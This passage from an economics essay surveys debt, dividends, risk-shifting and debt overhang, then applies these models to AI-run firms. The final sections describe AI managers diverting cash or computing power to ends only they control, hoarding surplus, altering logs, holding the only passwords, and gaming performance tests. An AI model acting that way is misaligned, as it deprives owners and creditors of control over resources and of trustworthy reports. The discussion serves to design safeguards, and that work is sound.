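A company in the United States can halt most of these steps by filing for reorganization under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. The filing triggers an automatic stay, which generally prevents creditors from collecting debts or seizing collateral without the court's permission. The company becomes a "debtor in possession," and its existing managers normally stay in charge. They can run the ordinary business without court approval, but they need it for major transactions outside that business. They also need the consent of the lender or the court to spend cash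 that serves as collateral.

The court can replace the managers with a trustee for reasons such as fraud, incompetence or gross mismanagement, but this is unusual. For the first 120 days, only the company may propose a plan for dealing with its debts, and the court can extend that period to up to 18 months. Creditors vote on the plan in classes. A class accepts it if the creditors voting in favor hold at least two-thirds of the debt voted and are more than half of those voting. If reorganization fails, the court can convert the case to a Chapter 7 liquidation, in which a trustee takes over.

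Chapter 11 can therefore weaken the threat of liquidation that supports the debt. If delay and legal fees reduced the lender's expected liquidation proceeds from 60 to 45, the manager in the earlier example could offer as little as 45. But a company in bankruptcy often needs new loans, and the lenders who provide them can demand changes in management.

### What default costs managers

Many managers of distressed firms appear to lose their jobs, even though the law lets them stay at first. In *Management Turnover and Financial Distress* (1989), Stuart Gilson studied 381 companies listed on American exchanges whose share prices had fallen sharply between 1979 and 1984. In an average year, 52 percent of the firms that were in default, bankrupt or restructuring their debt to avoid bankruptcy changed a senior manager, compared with 19 percent of the other highly unprofitable firms in the sample.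 None of the managers who left the distressed firms held a senior post at another listed company in the next three years.

The comparison with other unprofitable firms makes it less likely that poor results alone explain the departures. It doesn't isolate the effect of default, because the firms that defaulted may also have had worse managers or worse prospects. But Gilson found that bank lenders initiated a significant number of the departures, which is direct evidence that creditors used their power.

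In *How Costly Is Corporate Bankruptcy for the CEO?* (2016), Espen Eckbo, Karin Thorburn and Wei Wang followed the chief executives of more than 300 large American public companies that filed for Chapter 11 between 1996 and 2007. About a third continued to work as executives, and the median change in their pay was zero. Among those who left the executive labor market, the median loss of pay up to age 65 had a present value of about $7 million, or five times their annual pay before they left.

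The chief executives also lost a median of about $11 million on their shares. Much of that loss probably came from their firms' decline rather than the bankruptcy filing, so it overstates what default itself cost them. The loss of future pay is closer to the penalty in the models, but it varies widely among them. A chief executive who expects to find another executive job expects to lose much less from default than one who doesn't. An AI manager, which draws no salary, would not suffer the same losses.

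### Soft budget constraints

Even a severe penalty for default has little effect if the manager expects a rescue. Suppose default would cost a manager 100, but a rescue would remove the whole cost. If the probability of rescue is q, the expected cost of default is 100(1 − q). A manager who owes 60 and could pay will prefer to default once q exceeds 0.4.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this problem the soft budget constraint. He observed that socialist states repeatedly rescued loss-making enterprises with subsidies, tax relief and easy credit. Managers came to expect the help, so they had less reason to control costs and more reason to win favor with the officials who could provide it. One unexpected rescue need not have this effect, because the harm comes from managers expecting to be rescued again.

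In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995), Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explain why a lender who cares only about money may keep rescuing bad projects. Suppose a lender puts 100 into a project without knowing whether it is good. A bad project brings in nothing at first, but a second loan of 100 would let it repay 150. The lender would lose 50 over the two loans, so it would not have funded the project had it known it was bad. But once the first 100 is spent, refusing the second loan would mean losing 100 instead of 50. The lender makes the second loan, so managers with bad projects have no reason not to apply.

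Dewatripont and Maskin argue that splitting credit among smaller lenders can make a threat to refuse a second loan credible. If the first lender cannot afford the second loan, another must provide it and will take part of the repayment, so the first lender has less reason to monitor the project closely. Suppose that weaker monitoring reduces the repayment from 150 to 90. A second loan of 100 would then lose money, and managers who expect a refusal will not propose bad projects.

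The same refusal can stop good projects that are slow to pay off, because they too need a second loan. But a state that both owns an organization and lends to it can usually afford the second loan, so its threat to refuse is hard to believe.

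## Models of repeated fundraising from less informed investors

A new investor can refuse to provide money because, unlike a lender trying to rescue an earlier loan, it has no past investment to protect. If an organization is always short of cash, its managers have to persuade such an investor to fund each expansion.

### Paying out cash and asking for it back

Frank Easterbrook used this idea in *Two Agency-Cost Explanations of Dividends* (1984) to explain why firms pay dividends when they also need money. Jensen credits him and Michael Rozeff with the idea. The practice was a puzzle because Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani had shown in 1961 that dividends cannot change a firm's value if its investments stay the same, as Goshen explains in *Shareholder Dividend Options*. A firm that pays out 80 and then raises 80 by selling new shares leaves its owners no richer, and fees and taxes make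 them poorer.

Easterbrook replied that the investments may not stay the same. To get the 80 back, managers must show their plans to lenders, new shareholders and an underwriter, the bank that sells the new securities. Any of them can ask questions, demand changes or offer a low price. Existing shareholders could ask the same questions, but each owns a small part of the firm and so would receive little of the benefit.

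This requires a larger payout than Jensen's. The firm in the opening example could pay out its free cash flow of 60 and still spend 80 on good projects without consulting anyone. It would have to raise money from investors only if it also had to pay out some of the 80.

Large dividends alone don't show that anyone inspects a firm's plans. *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* estimates that the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 would have held $1.8 trillion in cash, instead of $160 billion, if they had never paid dividends. The payments removed much money from managers' control, but the firms may have funded their projects from what remained. Goshen reports that American corporations financed 74.7 percent of their new investment internally between 1981 and 1991. Publicly traded firms sold additional shares about once every 18.5 years on average.

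A firm can raise the 80 by borrowing, but inspection and debt have separate effects. Inspection happens before the manager gets the money, while debt restrains the manager afterwards, when payments fall due. A manager with enough cash can make those payments without explaining anything. Inspection can work equally well when the firm sells shares, which carry no threat of default, but it stops as soon as the firm can pay for its own projects.

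### Who pays for the inspection

Underwriters, lawyers and auditors take their fees out of the money raised, so existing shareholders bear the cost. New investors also spend time studying the firm, and can make up for it by paying less for the shares. Like other monitoring, inspection is worthwhile only if it prevents more waste than it costs. Rozeff (1982) explains dividends by this tradeoff, since a higher payout raises the cost of outside financing but lowers the cost of managers' misconduct.

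Easterbrook (1984), in *Managers' Discretion and Investors' Welfare*, argues that managers also lose when investors expect poor treatment, because those investors pay less for the firm's securities. Managers who want to raise money therefore have a reason to make binding promises. This argument is most persuasive for founders, who own the firm when they first sell shares. A later manager who owns 1 percent of the shares bears only 1 percent of any discount. Easterbrook relies on competition, including the risk that a rival team will take over the firm, to discipline such managers over years and decades. He accepts that competition will not prevent all waste.

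Another difficulty is that new shareholders lose nothing on a bad project if they buy at a fair price. Suppose the debt-free firm in Hart and Moore's example sells shares, instead of borrowing, to raise the 40 it needs for a project that costs 50 and returns 30. The firm will later receive 130 in total, so investors who understand the project perfectly will ask for 40/130 of the firm, or about 31 percent. They break even, and the old shareholders end up with 90 instead of 110.

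The low share price would reveal the waste, but it would stop the manager only if the manager owned many shares or feared dismissal or a takeover. New investors have a stronger reason to refuse when the firm has little to offer besides the project, because nobody would put up 50 for the project alone when it will return only 30.

### Myers and Majluf: good projects lost to mispricing

The models so far assume that investors can value what they buy. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf dropped that assumption in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984). In their model, the manager knows what the firm is worth and acts for its existing shareholders, while investors know only the probability of each possible value.

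Suppose a firm's existing assets are worth either 150 or 50, with equal probability. It has a project that costs 100 and would add 20 to the firm's value if the assets are worth 150, or 10 if they are worth 50. The firm has no spare cash, so it must sell shares to raise the money.

If both types of firm sell shares, investors cannot tell them apart. Including the project's gain, the old shareholders' stake is worth either 170 or 60, an average of 115. Investors who add 100 will therefore ask for 100/215 of the firm, or about 46.5 percent.

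| | Stronger firm | Weaker firm |
|---|---|---|
| Existing assets | 150 | 50 |
| Net gain from the project | 20 | 10 |
| Total value after raising 100 and investing it | 270 | 160 |
| Old shareholders' stake if both types sell shares | 144.4 | 85.6 |
| Old shareholders' stake if the firm does nothing | 150 | 50 |

Investors would pay 100 for shares in the stronger firm that are worth 125.6. That discount of 25.6 is more than the project's gain of 20, so the manager does better for the old shareholders by giving up the project. Investors anticipate this and conclude that any firm selling shares is the weaker type. They pay a fair price for the weaker firm's shares, and its old shareholders end up with 60. Half of firms are the stronger type and forgo the gain of 20, so the average loss is 10 per firm.

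A firm with 100 in cash would avoid this problem, but a reserve of 22 would be enough to save the project. The stronger firm loses about 0.256 on each unit it raises, so the discount stays below 20 if it raises less than about 78.

A loan would do the same. Either type of firm could repay 100, since its final value would be 270 or 160, so the lender needn't know which type it is dealing with. Myers (1984), in *Capital Structure Puzzle*, describes the resulting "pecking order," in which firms prefer internal funds to debt, and debt to new shares. But a loan this safe gives the lender little reason to examine the project. Even if the project lost half of the 100 invested in it, the weaker firm would have 50 from the project and 50 from its old assets, just enough to repay the loan.

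Goshen treats American firms' heavy use of retained earnings as a way to escape capital market scrutiny. Under the pecking order theory, managers loyal to their shareholders would also use retained earnings first, to avoid selling shares too cheaply. The 74.7 percent figure fits both explanations.

### Formal and real authority

Investors who cannot judge a plan may still approve it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A board that can reject any project but always accepts the manager's advice has only formal authority.

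In the model, a principal and an agent both study a set of possible projects. The principal has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. An informed principal chooses the project she prefers. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favorite and she approves it. If neither is informed, they choose no project, because some of the projects would be very bad.

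Let B be the principal's profit from her preferred project. The agent's favorite gives her αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when their interests are closer. Before the cost of studying the projects, her expected profit is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose E is 0.2, e is 0.8, B is 100 and α is 0.5. The principal chooses the project herself 20 percent of the time and approves the agent's choice 64 percent of the time. Her expected profit is 52. If she rejected every proposal she couldn't check, it would be 20. She therefore has good reason to approve projects she doesn't understand, even though she knows the agent's interests differ from hers.

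A principal investigates each project less when overseeing many agents or when waiting would mean losing sales. Spreading ownership can also reduce investigation, since each owner gets a smaller share of the benefit from studying a project. With some cost functions, though, having more owners study a project makes it more likely that at least one becomes informed about it.

In this model, an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to look for projects, so a principal can gain by being somewhat inattentive. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases in which everyone knows in advance what the agent must not do, such as embezzle money, and closer checking improves his behavior. Investors may therefore have more success checking that a manager spent the 80 as promised than judging whether the plan was good.

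When their interests are far enough apart, the agent does better by withholding information that would make the principal's investigation easier. An AI manager that prepared the only usable forecasts could have real authority over a human board in the same way, and investors who also rely on AI systems might face the same problem.

A veto can still matter when a proposal might lose money. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal approves readily because the agent's proposal never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. If one of the possible projects would lose money and the agent has verifiable evidence, she can refuse to approve anything until he uses it to rule that project out. Signed customer orders might be such evidence, but a sales forecast usually would not.

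An investor who has no evidence about which proposals are good has to judge them by their average. Suppose 80 percent of proposals gain 20 and the other 20 percent lose 40. The average proposal gains 8, so she will fund the bad ones too. If only 20 percent gained 20 and the other 80 percent lost 40, the average would be a loss of 28, and she would refuse even the good ones.

Investors may find a firm's rules easier to judge than its projects. Easterbrook points out that outsiders can readily see how a firm is governed, but not how its managers behave from day to day. For example, they can see whether shareholders can replace the board before they invest.

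### Myers: dividends under threat of withdrawal

*Outside Equity* (Myers 2000) models investors who cannot verify what a business earns or what its assets are worth, and cannot stop the insiders who run it from taking the cash. The model resembles Hart and Moore's model of default, except that the investors hold shares, so no payment is ever due. The investors do have enforceable rights to the assets. To keep them from withdrawing those assets, the insiders must pay a dividend each period that is large enough to make it worthwhile for the investors to stay for another period.

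Suppose investors could take out assets worth 100 and earn 10 percent on them elsewhere. A dividend of 10 is then enough to keep them invested. If the business earns 25, the insiders keep 15, and if it earns 70, they keep 60. Investors can enforce this dividend without understanding the insiders' projects, but it leaves the rest of the earnings with the insiders.

The next dividend also depends on how the insiders use the surplus. If they leave 60 in an account that the investors could claim, the dividend must rise by 6, but it need not rise at all if they spend the 60 on specialized equipment with no resale value. The threat of withdrawal may therefore do little to discourage expansion into such assets.

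Myers finds that the insiders must also invest some of their own money and have some protection from the investors. If investors could intervene whenever they liked, they could wait until the insiders had built the business and then take its value. Insiders who expected that would not build it. An agreement can limit intervention, and so can the difficulty of getting many shareholders to act together.

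Myers's earlier *Outside Equity Financing* compares two ways of arranging outside equity. In a partnership, outside investors commit their assets for a fixed period. In a corporation, they commit them indefinitely but can remove the insiders at any time. Selling shares to the public scatters ownership, which in Easterbrook's account leaves managers unsupervised. In Myers's model, weakening the outsiders' power this way can be efficient if it keeps the insiders willing to invest.

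### When to let managers keep the cash

Retained cash lets a manager fund good projects when investors would underprice the firm's shares, but also bad projects that investors would refuse to fund. Which effect is larger depends on the manager as well as the projects. In Myers and Majluf's example, the stronger firm gives up a good project because its manager is loyal to the old shareholders and won't let the value of their stake fall from 150 to 144.4. A manager who mainly wanted to expand would sell the shares anyway, and the project would go ahead at the old shareholders' expense. The managers who forgo good projects in this model are therefore the loyal ones, who least need inspection.

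An example with invented numbers combines the two effects. Half the time, a firm has the good project from Myers and Majluf's example. The other half, its only project would lose 20, and only an expansionist manager, not a loyal one, would undertake it. The owners think the manager is loyal with probability m. If the firm must raise all its money from outside investors, they stop a fraction s of the bad projects that managers propose.

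Outside fundraising then costs an average of 5m in lost good projects and saves 10(1 − m)s in waste. If the manager is equally likely to be loyal or expansionist, fundraising is worthwhile only if investors stop at least half of the bad projects. If m is 0.25, stopping one in six is enough. Once m exceeds two-thirds, fundraising costs more than it saves even if investors stop every bad project. Fees for raising the money would further weaken the case for fundraising.

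Retaining cash is therefore most useful in a young firm with many good projects and assets that outsiders find hard to value, while inspection is more useful in a mature firm with steady earnings and few good projects left. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025) reports that firms mature enough to distribute cash dominate the public stock markets by value. But these firms can usually pay for their own projects, so they may never have to raise money from investors unless something forces them to pay out their cash first.

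Goshen proposes letting each existing shareholder choose, once a year, whether to take their part of the firm's earnings in cash or leave it in the firm in return for new shares. Managers would have to persuade shareholders to leave the money in, even if the firm didn't need to raise more. The shareholders would still depend largely on those managers to tell them what the firm's projects were worth.

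## Risk-shifting and underinvestment caused by debt

Debt can take surplus cash from managers even when investors cannot judge the managers' plans. But once repayment is in doubt, it can also make a bad gamble attractive to shareholders and a good project unattractive. This is because shareholders have limited liability. They keep everything left after the firm repays its creditors, but they don't have to cover any shortfall.

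### Gambling with the creditors' money

Suppose a firm has 50 in cash, no other assets and a debt of 60. It can spend the 50 on a gamble that pays 200 with probability 0.15 and nothing otherwise. The gamble pays 30 on average, so the firm's expected loss is 20.

| Expected payoff | Keep the cash | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 0 | 21 |
| Creditors | 50 | 9 |
| Total | 50 | 30 |

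If the firm keeps the cash, its creditors take all of it. If it gambles the cash and succeeds, the creditors collect the 60 they are owed and the shareholders get the other 140. Economists call taking the gamble risk-shifting, because the shareholders keep the gains while the creditors bear most of the loss.

Jensen and Meckling liken risk-shifting to playing poker on borrowed money with only a small stake of one's own. They doubt that anyone would lend $100 million to an entrepreneur who had put in $10,000. In their formal version, an owner chooses between two investments that cost the same and pay the same on average but differ in risk. Shares in an indebted firm resemble an option to buy the firm back from its creditors by repaying the debt. The option is worth more when the outcome is more uncertain, so the owner gains by promising lenders the safer investment and then making the riskier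 one. The owner may do this even if the riskier investment is worth less overall, as it is in the example.

Lenders who foresaw the gamble would pay only 9 for the promise of 60, ignoring interest. The owner who issued the debt would then bear the loss of 20, so they would gain by spending anything less than 20 on a guarantee not to gamble. A covenant could forbid this particular gamble, but Jensen and Meckling argue that covenants offering complete protection would have to be so detailed that the lenders would almost be running the firm.

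Shareholders may prefer to gamble even while the firm can still pay its debt. With 70 in cash, they could have a certain 10 or take the gamble for an average of 24. They would prefer the gamble whenever the firm had less than about 86 in cash. A firm with plenty of cash and moderate debt therefore has little reason to take such a gamble, although a few bad years could give it one.

### Good projects that shareholders refuse

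In Hart and Moore's model, long-term debt stops a manager from financing bad projects but sometimes blocks good ones too. Myers shows in *The Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1976) that debt can block good projects even when managers act entirely in shareholders' interests. The paper, published as a journal article in 1977, is the standard account of debt overhang.

Suppose a firm has assets worth 50 and again owes 60. A project costs 10 and is certain to return 15, but the shareholders would have to supply the 10. If they did, the firm would be worth 65 and creditors would take 60. The shareholders would get back only 5 for their 10, so they refuse, and the firm forgoes a gain of 5. They would agree only if the project returned at least 20.

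The creditors could rescue the project by reducing the debt to between 50 and 55. If they reduced it to 53, for example, the shareholders would get back 12 for their 10, and the creditors would receive 53 instead of 50. Myers thinks such a bargain is possible but costly, because creditors need to know what the project is worth. The shareholders have a reason to understate its value, since a less profitable project would need a larger debt reduction.

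Short-term debt avoids the underinvestment problem if it matures before the firm has to decide on the project. The firm and its lenders then settle the old debt before anyone puts in new money. Myers considers regularly renewing short-term loans nearly ideal, apart from the cost of maintaining such a close relationship with a lender.

Lenders can also restrict dividends. Suppose 10 of the firm's 50 is in cash. If shareholders could withdraw it, they would do so instead of funding the project. If a covenant prevents that, they lose nothing by letting the firm invest, and the creditors end up with 55 instead of 50. Myers compares shareholders who accept such restrictions to Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast. The restriction can also do harm, because a firm barred from paying out its cash might have nothing good to spend it on.

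Debt and mandatory payouts can conflict, because lenders to a weak firm may insist that it keep its cash, which a manager can still spend.

### Ski hotels and mine cleanup

Myers counts ordinary spending on maintenance, advertising and training among the investments that debt overhang can discourage. An owner who expects the bank to take most of the gain from an improvement has little reason to make it. Giroud, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Snow and Leverage* (2012) by studying heavily indebted Austrian ski hotels whose banks had restructured their loans.

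Banks may forgive more debt when they expect a hotel to recover, so simply comparing hotels before and after debt relief could mislead. The researchers used unexpectedly good or bad snow before the restructuring to isolate changes in debt that did not reflect the hotel's prospects. Snow helps a bank judge why a hotel defaulted. A default after a poor winter may be bad luck, but one after a good winter looks more like poor management or a strategic refusal to pay.

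Most of the hotels received substantial debt forgiveness. In an earlier version of the study, the same four researchers (Stomper, Mueller and colleagues) estimated that leverage fell by about 23 percent on average and that operating performance improved by about 28 percent as a result. In another version, Giroud and colleagues found that lower debt reduced overhead, wages and input costs and increased sales.

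The method requires past snowfall to affect later performance only through debt. A hotel recovering from a bad winter might improve without any debt relief, which would make the relief look more effective than it was. But better weather would not normally reduce overhead. The result therefore supports the theory and limits Jensen's claim that debt makes managers more efficient, because these hotels had so much debt that reducing it improved their control of costs.

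Overhang can also come from obligations other than loans. Wittry (2021), in *(Debt) Overhang*, studied resource extraction firms that had to restore the land they had used. He could measure these firms' investment opportunities before seeing which ones they took. Uncollateralized cleanup liabilities led firms to postpone or give up profitable investments, while traditional debt caused few such distortions.

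Wittry concludes that overhang from traditional debt is avoidable but that overhang from unsecured cleanup obligations is costly to resolve. This suggests that the terms of a claim matter as well as its size. A bank can accept 53 instead of 60 if that brings in new investment, but a regulator may be unable to accept a cleanup that is only seven-eighths complete.

### Tests of risk-shifting

Chen and Duchin describe the evidence on risk-shifting as mixed. Assaf Eisdorfer's *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (2008) is among the best-known studies to find it. Uncertainty usually gives a firm a reason to delay an investment it cannot undo. Eisdorfer reasoned that uncertainty should have the opposite effect in a distressed firm if its shareholders gain from risk.

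Using 40 years of data, Eisdorfer found that distressed firms invested more when volatility was higher. Their investments also created less value when uncertainty was high, as risk-shifting predicts. The study covers many kinds of firm, but Eisdorfer inferred their motives from the timing and value of investment and did not directly measure each project's risk.

The oil and gas industry allows a more direct test because firms must report exploratory drilling separately from development drilling in proven areas. Gilje (2015), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, collected these drilling figures for 184 American firms between 1997 and 2010. About 26 percent of their exploratory wells failed, compared with 4 percent of development wells. The average firm put 32 percent of its capital spending into exploration.

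Firms with more debt took less risk. In years when a firm's leverage was in the top quarter of the sample, exploration's share of spending was about seven percentage points lower, or 21.6 percent of the average share. Firms also explored less in the year before bankruptcy, although the sample contains only 16 bankruptcies.

Firms planning safer projects might have been able to borrow more, which would produce the same pattern. Gilje dealt with this by studying the unexpected falls in energy prices in 1998 and 2008. In January 2008, futures markets implied a December oil price of about $94 a barrel, but the actual price was $41. The falls could affect two firms with equal debt very differently, depending on their mix of oil and gas reserves.

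The estimated probability of default rose from 3 to 44 percent among the firms whose leverage rose most, and from 4 to 18 percent in a comparison group that had started with similar leverage. The first group then cut exploration's share of spending by about 24 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Total investment was similar in the two groups afterwards, so a lack of money to drill is unlikely to explain the difference. Gilje found no such difference around placebo shocks in 2001 and 2005.

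This is strong evidence against risk-shifting in an industry well suited to it, because a well usually takes a few months at most and a big discovery could save a failing firm. But the study measures risk rather than waste, and some of the exploration these firms gave up may have been worthwhile. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) found a different distortion among 69 oil and gas firms. Firms with high debt completed projects early at the expense of long-run returns, especially before renegotiating their loans, apparently to show lenders more valuable collateral.

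### Why the findings conflict

Creditors' power may explain much of the disagreement. In Gilje's study, firms with short-term debt, bank debt and strict financial covenants reduced risk the most. None of the loan contracts he examined limited exploration directly. But a firm close to breaching a covenant on its earnings or debt has reason to avoid the risk of a dry well, and a bank whose loan is soon due for renewal can object to the firm's plans.

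*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) used hurricane strikes as shocks to American industrial firms. It found that moderately distressed firms responded by investing in risky, low-value lines of business, and that they failed at unusually high rates after a strike. Highly distressed firms did not make such investments, because they had violated covenants and their creditors had gained control.

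On this account, shareholders are most likely to gamble when the firm is weak enough to make risk attractive but not yet weak enough for creditors to intervene. Most of Gilje's firms would have had little chance to gamble if their banks intervened early. This doesn't fully reconcile the studies, because Gilje found that exploration fell as leverage rose across his whole sample, where the average estimated probability of default was only 8 percent.

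The need to borrow again can also discourage owners from shifting risk to creditors. In Jensen and Meckling's example, the owner invests only once, but they note that an owner with a reputation for exploiting creditors will pay more for later funds. *Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk-Shifting* finds that firms' operating risk rises significantly after they issue debt. The rise is larger among firms that don't issue debt again, as the reputation argument predicts. Some firms may have borrowed because they already planned riskier projects, so the increase doesn't show that debt caused the risk.

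### A manager who wants the firm to survive

The theory of risk-shifting assumes that managers want what shareholders want, but often they don't. Jensen and Meckling observe in a footnote that managers have a reason to avoid risk if creditors could dismiss them in bankruptcy, even when shareholders would gain from the risk. Gilje likewise suggests that managers may be cautious near default because they worry about their careers. An AI manager instructed to keep the organization running could also be cautious, even with no career to protect.

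Suppose a manager cares only whether the firm can repay its debt of 60 and stay in business. The gamble from the first example still costs 50 and pays 200 with probability 0.15.

| Firm's cash | Shareholders' expected payoff without the gamble | With the gamble | Chance of survival without the gamble | With the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 21 | 0% | 15% |
| 70 | 10 | 24 | 100% | 15% |
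| 100 | 40 | 28.5 | 100% | 15% |

If the firm has 70 in cash, shareholders would want the gamble but the manager would refuse it, which protects the creditors. If it has 50, the manager would also take the gamble, because the firm is otherwise certain to fail. A manager with this aim can seem prudent for years and become reckless only when default is close. Such a manager has less reason to gamble if creditors would keep the firm running after a default.

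Even then, the manager and the shareholders would choose different gambles. Another project costing 50 might pay 60 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. It would lose only 8 on average and give the firm a much better chance of survival. But shareholders would receive nothing from it even if it succeeded, so they would prefer the more wasteful gamble.

The manager's caution is costly when the firm is solvent. Suppose the firm has 100, owes 60, and can spend 50 on a project that pays 200 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The project gains 50 on average and would raise the shareholders' expected payoff from 40 to 95. A manager concerned only with survival would reject it, because failure would leave the firm with 50, too little to repay its debt.

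Debt overhang doesn't depend on the manager's aims in the same way, because the shareholders must supply the money and can refuse. A manager bent on survival would want the safe project that returns 15, since it would raise the firm's assets to 65, enough to repay the full debt of 60. The shareholders would still refuse, because they would put in 10 and get back only 5. A manager who foresaw this would have a reason to keep cash in good years to avoid needing the shareholders' money in bad ones.

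## Applying the models to AI managers

Economists built these models of debt around human managers. People who run a firm usually gain from running it, lose something if it defaults and cannot take its buildings with them if they leave. Lenders can see and seize what the firm owns, judge its plans for themselves and replace its managers. Each of these assumptions could hold for one AI-run organization and fail for another.

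### What an AI manager has to lose

Debt restrains managers who expect to gain from staying in control. An AI manager would expect to gain if its goal required the organization's budget next year as well as this year. In Bolton and Scharfstein's model, a manager pays 60 now to obtain another year worth 80. An AI manager that gave next year's results half the weight of this year's would value that year at only 40, so it would keep the 60. Training and instructions determine this weight, and the owners may not know what it is.

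For debt to restrain a manager, default must also take something away from the manager. An AI manager has no pay or career to lose, but it could lose the money, staff and computing power it uses to pursue its goal. How much that matters depends on the goal. A system told to double one shop's revenue fails if a receiver closes the shop. A system whose training led it to seek high scores on any task may lose little, since its developer can keep running copies of it for other customers. Bankruptcy might not remove the AI manager, because Chapter 11 normally leaves a company's managers in place. It could therefore keep spending after the filing unless the board or the court cut off its access.

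In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the best argument that an AI manager would have something to lose. They propose an "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. Like the company in Delaware's draft law, it would be a legal entity in its own right. According to their "resource constraint thesis," AI systems need resources whatever their goals are, above all computing power, because they cannot run without it. An A-corp that harms someone may have to pay damages, which leaves its managers less to spend on their goals. The managers therefore have a reason to take precautions even if they care nothing about the law.

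Arbel and colleagues make this argument about legal liability, but it also applies to debt. If the managers would lose their computing power in a default, they have a reason to pay the lenders 60 to keep it. Competition could strengthen the effect. Arbel and colleagues expect badly governed A-corps to squander their resources and die out, leaving those whose managers pursue coherent goals. This is a long-run prediction, so it is less useful for judging how the earliest A-corps would respond to a threat.

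The thesis builds on instrumental convergence, so it also implies that an AI manager has a reason to withhold a surplus of 60 from the owners. Competition may not correct this, because an A-corp that hoards cash is less likely to fail than one that pays it out. If the thesis is right, owners should expect an AI manager to respond to threats against its budget but not to pay a dividend voluntarily.

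### Assets that creditors can reach

In Hart and Moore's 1998 model, a manager can divert cash but not physical assets. An AI manager might divert cash by spending it on things that only it can use. For example, it could prepay for computing power on an account it controls, or hire another AI system to work toward its goal. Once a system has used the computing power, creditors have nothing to recover. Diversion would be easy for a manager that could open accounts, sign contracts and move assets to other entities, but harder if the bank paid only approved suppliers and a person had to authorize large transfers.

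Creditors also need assets worth seizing. An AI-run software firm might rent its computers and own little besides cash, data and code. If creditors could sell these assets for only 10, instead of the 60 in Hart and Moore's example, a manager able to make the final offer could settle the debt for 10. An AI-run warehouse company that owned its building would be a much safer borrower.

Lenders might find it easier to see an AI manager's past actions than a human manager's. A firm could log every payment and instruction and give its lenders access to the log. This would help only if the manager couldn't alter the log.

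Reliable records would also weaken the case for debt. If owners could verify the firm's cash, they could replace a fixed payment of 60 with one due only in good years, which did much better in the example based on Stulz's model. But they would still need to know that good projects could use 80, and records of past payments can't establish what future projects will earn.

### Lenders and successors that use the same AI

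In Hart and Moore's model of long-term debt, new lenders block bad projects by refusing to fund them. To do this, lenders must notice mistakes that the manager has missed or concealed. Suppose an AI manager mistakes 10 of every 100 bad projects for good ones, and a lender's own review catches 8 of those 10, so only 2 get funding. If the lender instead gives the manager's figures to a copy of the same AI system, the copy may repeat all 10 mistakes.

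A different AI system would help, though perhaps not much if it relied on the same figures. Bank statements and signed customer orders would give the lender evidence that the manager hadn't produced. Debt depends less on assessing projects than fundraising does, because a lender owed 60 can see whether 60 arrived. After a default, however, the lender has to judge whether to accept a reduced payment, sell the assets or replace the manager.

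An AI manager may be easier to replace than a person. Another system could start work as soon as it had the firm's records and the authority to make payments. If the replacement could do the job equally well, the lender in the earlier bargaining example could insist on nearly the full 100. The manager would have more bargaining power if it had kept important information out of the records or held the only passwords.

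Replacing an AI manager does little good if the successor behaves the same way. A copy of the old manager would probably make the same decisions, and if it had the same goal, the old manager would lose little by handing control to it. Creditors therefore need a successor that can do the same work but doesn't share the old manager's goal.

### Who can sign for the money

An A-corp's owners would face a further difficulty because its managers would sign for it with a secure digital certificate. Under the proposal, a human owner would first grant the certificate to a high-level AI manager. The manager could then use it to make contracts, apply for loans and dispose of assets, and could give other AI systems limited permissions. The law would recognize an action as the A-corp's only if it was taken using the certificate.

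Suppose the owners want a dividend of 60, but only the manager can authorize payments. If the owners had kept the power to cancel the certificate, they could use it to stop the manager from spending, but then nobody could pay the dividend until they authorized someone else. Refusing to put in more money would have no immediate effect on an A-corp with a surplus. The owners could sell their stake, but a buyer who expected the same trouble would pay less for it.

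The amount a court could recover depends on how the A-corp holds its resources. The A-corp might hold 25 in a bank, 15 in a digital currency that moves only with the manager's private key, and 20 in prepaid computing power. A court could order the bank to pay out the 25, which is the only part of the 60 that the owners could count on recovering. The court could also order the A-corp to hand over the digital currency, but nobody could carry out that order without the key. The computing contract might not allow a refund, and the manager could use up the 20 before a hearing.

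Owners could protect themselves by keeping a second certificate that authorized dividends, along with the power to cancel the manager's. A bank account under a lender's control would offer creditors similar protection. These arrangements have an advantage over the threat of default because they work regardless of what the manager wants or fears, but the money must still be there when the owners or creditors ask for it.

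### Pinter's model of diverted computing power

An AI manager could also misuse computing power that its owners have already paid for. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a firm that gives an AI agent computing capacity A. The agent diverts an amount b to an unauthorized task and uses the remaining A − b for productive work. It chooses b to maximize

J = m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b)

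Π is the firm's profit, and f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorized task, such as passing a performance test without doing the work the owner intended. X is the total amount that AI agents divert across the economy, and m(X) is the share of profit that people can expect to keep given the risk of a common loss, which rises with X. The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity.

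In the main version, f(b) = ψ log(1 + b/b₀). The weight ψ measures how much the agent values the score, and b₀ controls how quickly the benefit of further diversion declines. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to its score as it would cost in expected profit. If prices are fixed and v is the expected marginal profit of useful work, then

b = ψ/v − b₀

With ψ = 10 and b₀ = 1, the agent diverts 4 units when v, the return to useful work, is 2. If v falls 20 percent to 1.6, diversion rises about 31 percent to 5.25 units. The agent would divert nothing if v were at least 10.

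The formula treats v as a constant, which is exact only if profit rises in proportion to the amount of useful work. In that case, b doesn't depend on how much capacity the agent has, unless it has too little to divert the full amount. This matters for any attempt to restrain an AI manager by taking resources away. With v at 2, cutting capacity would have the following effect:

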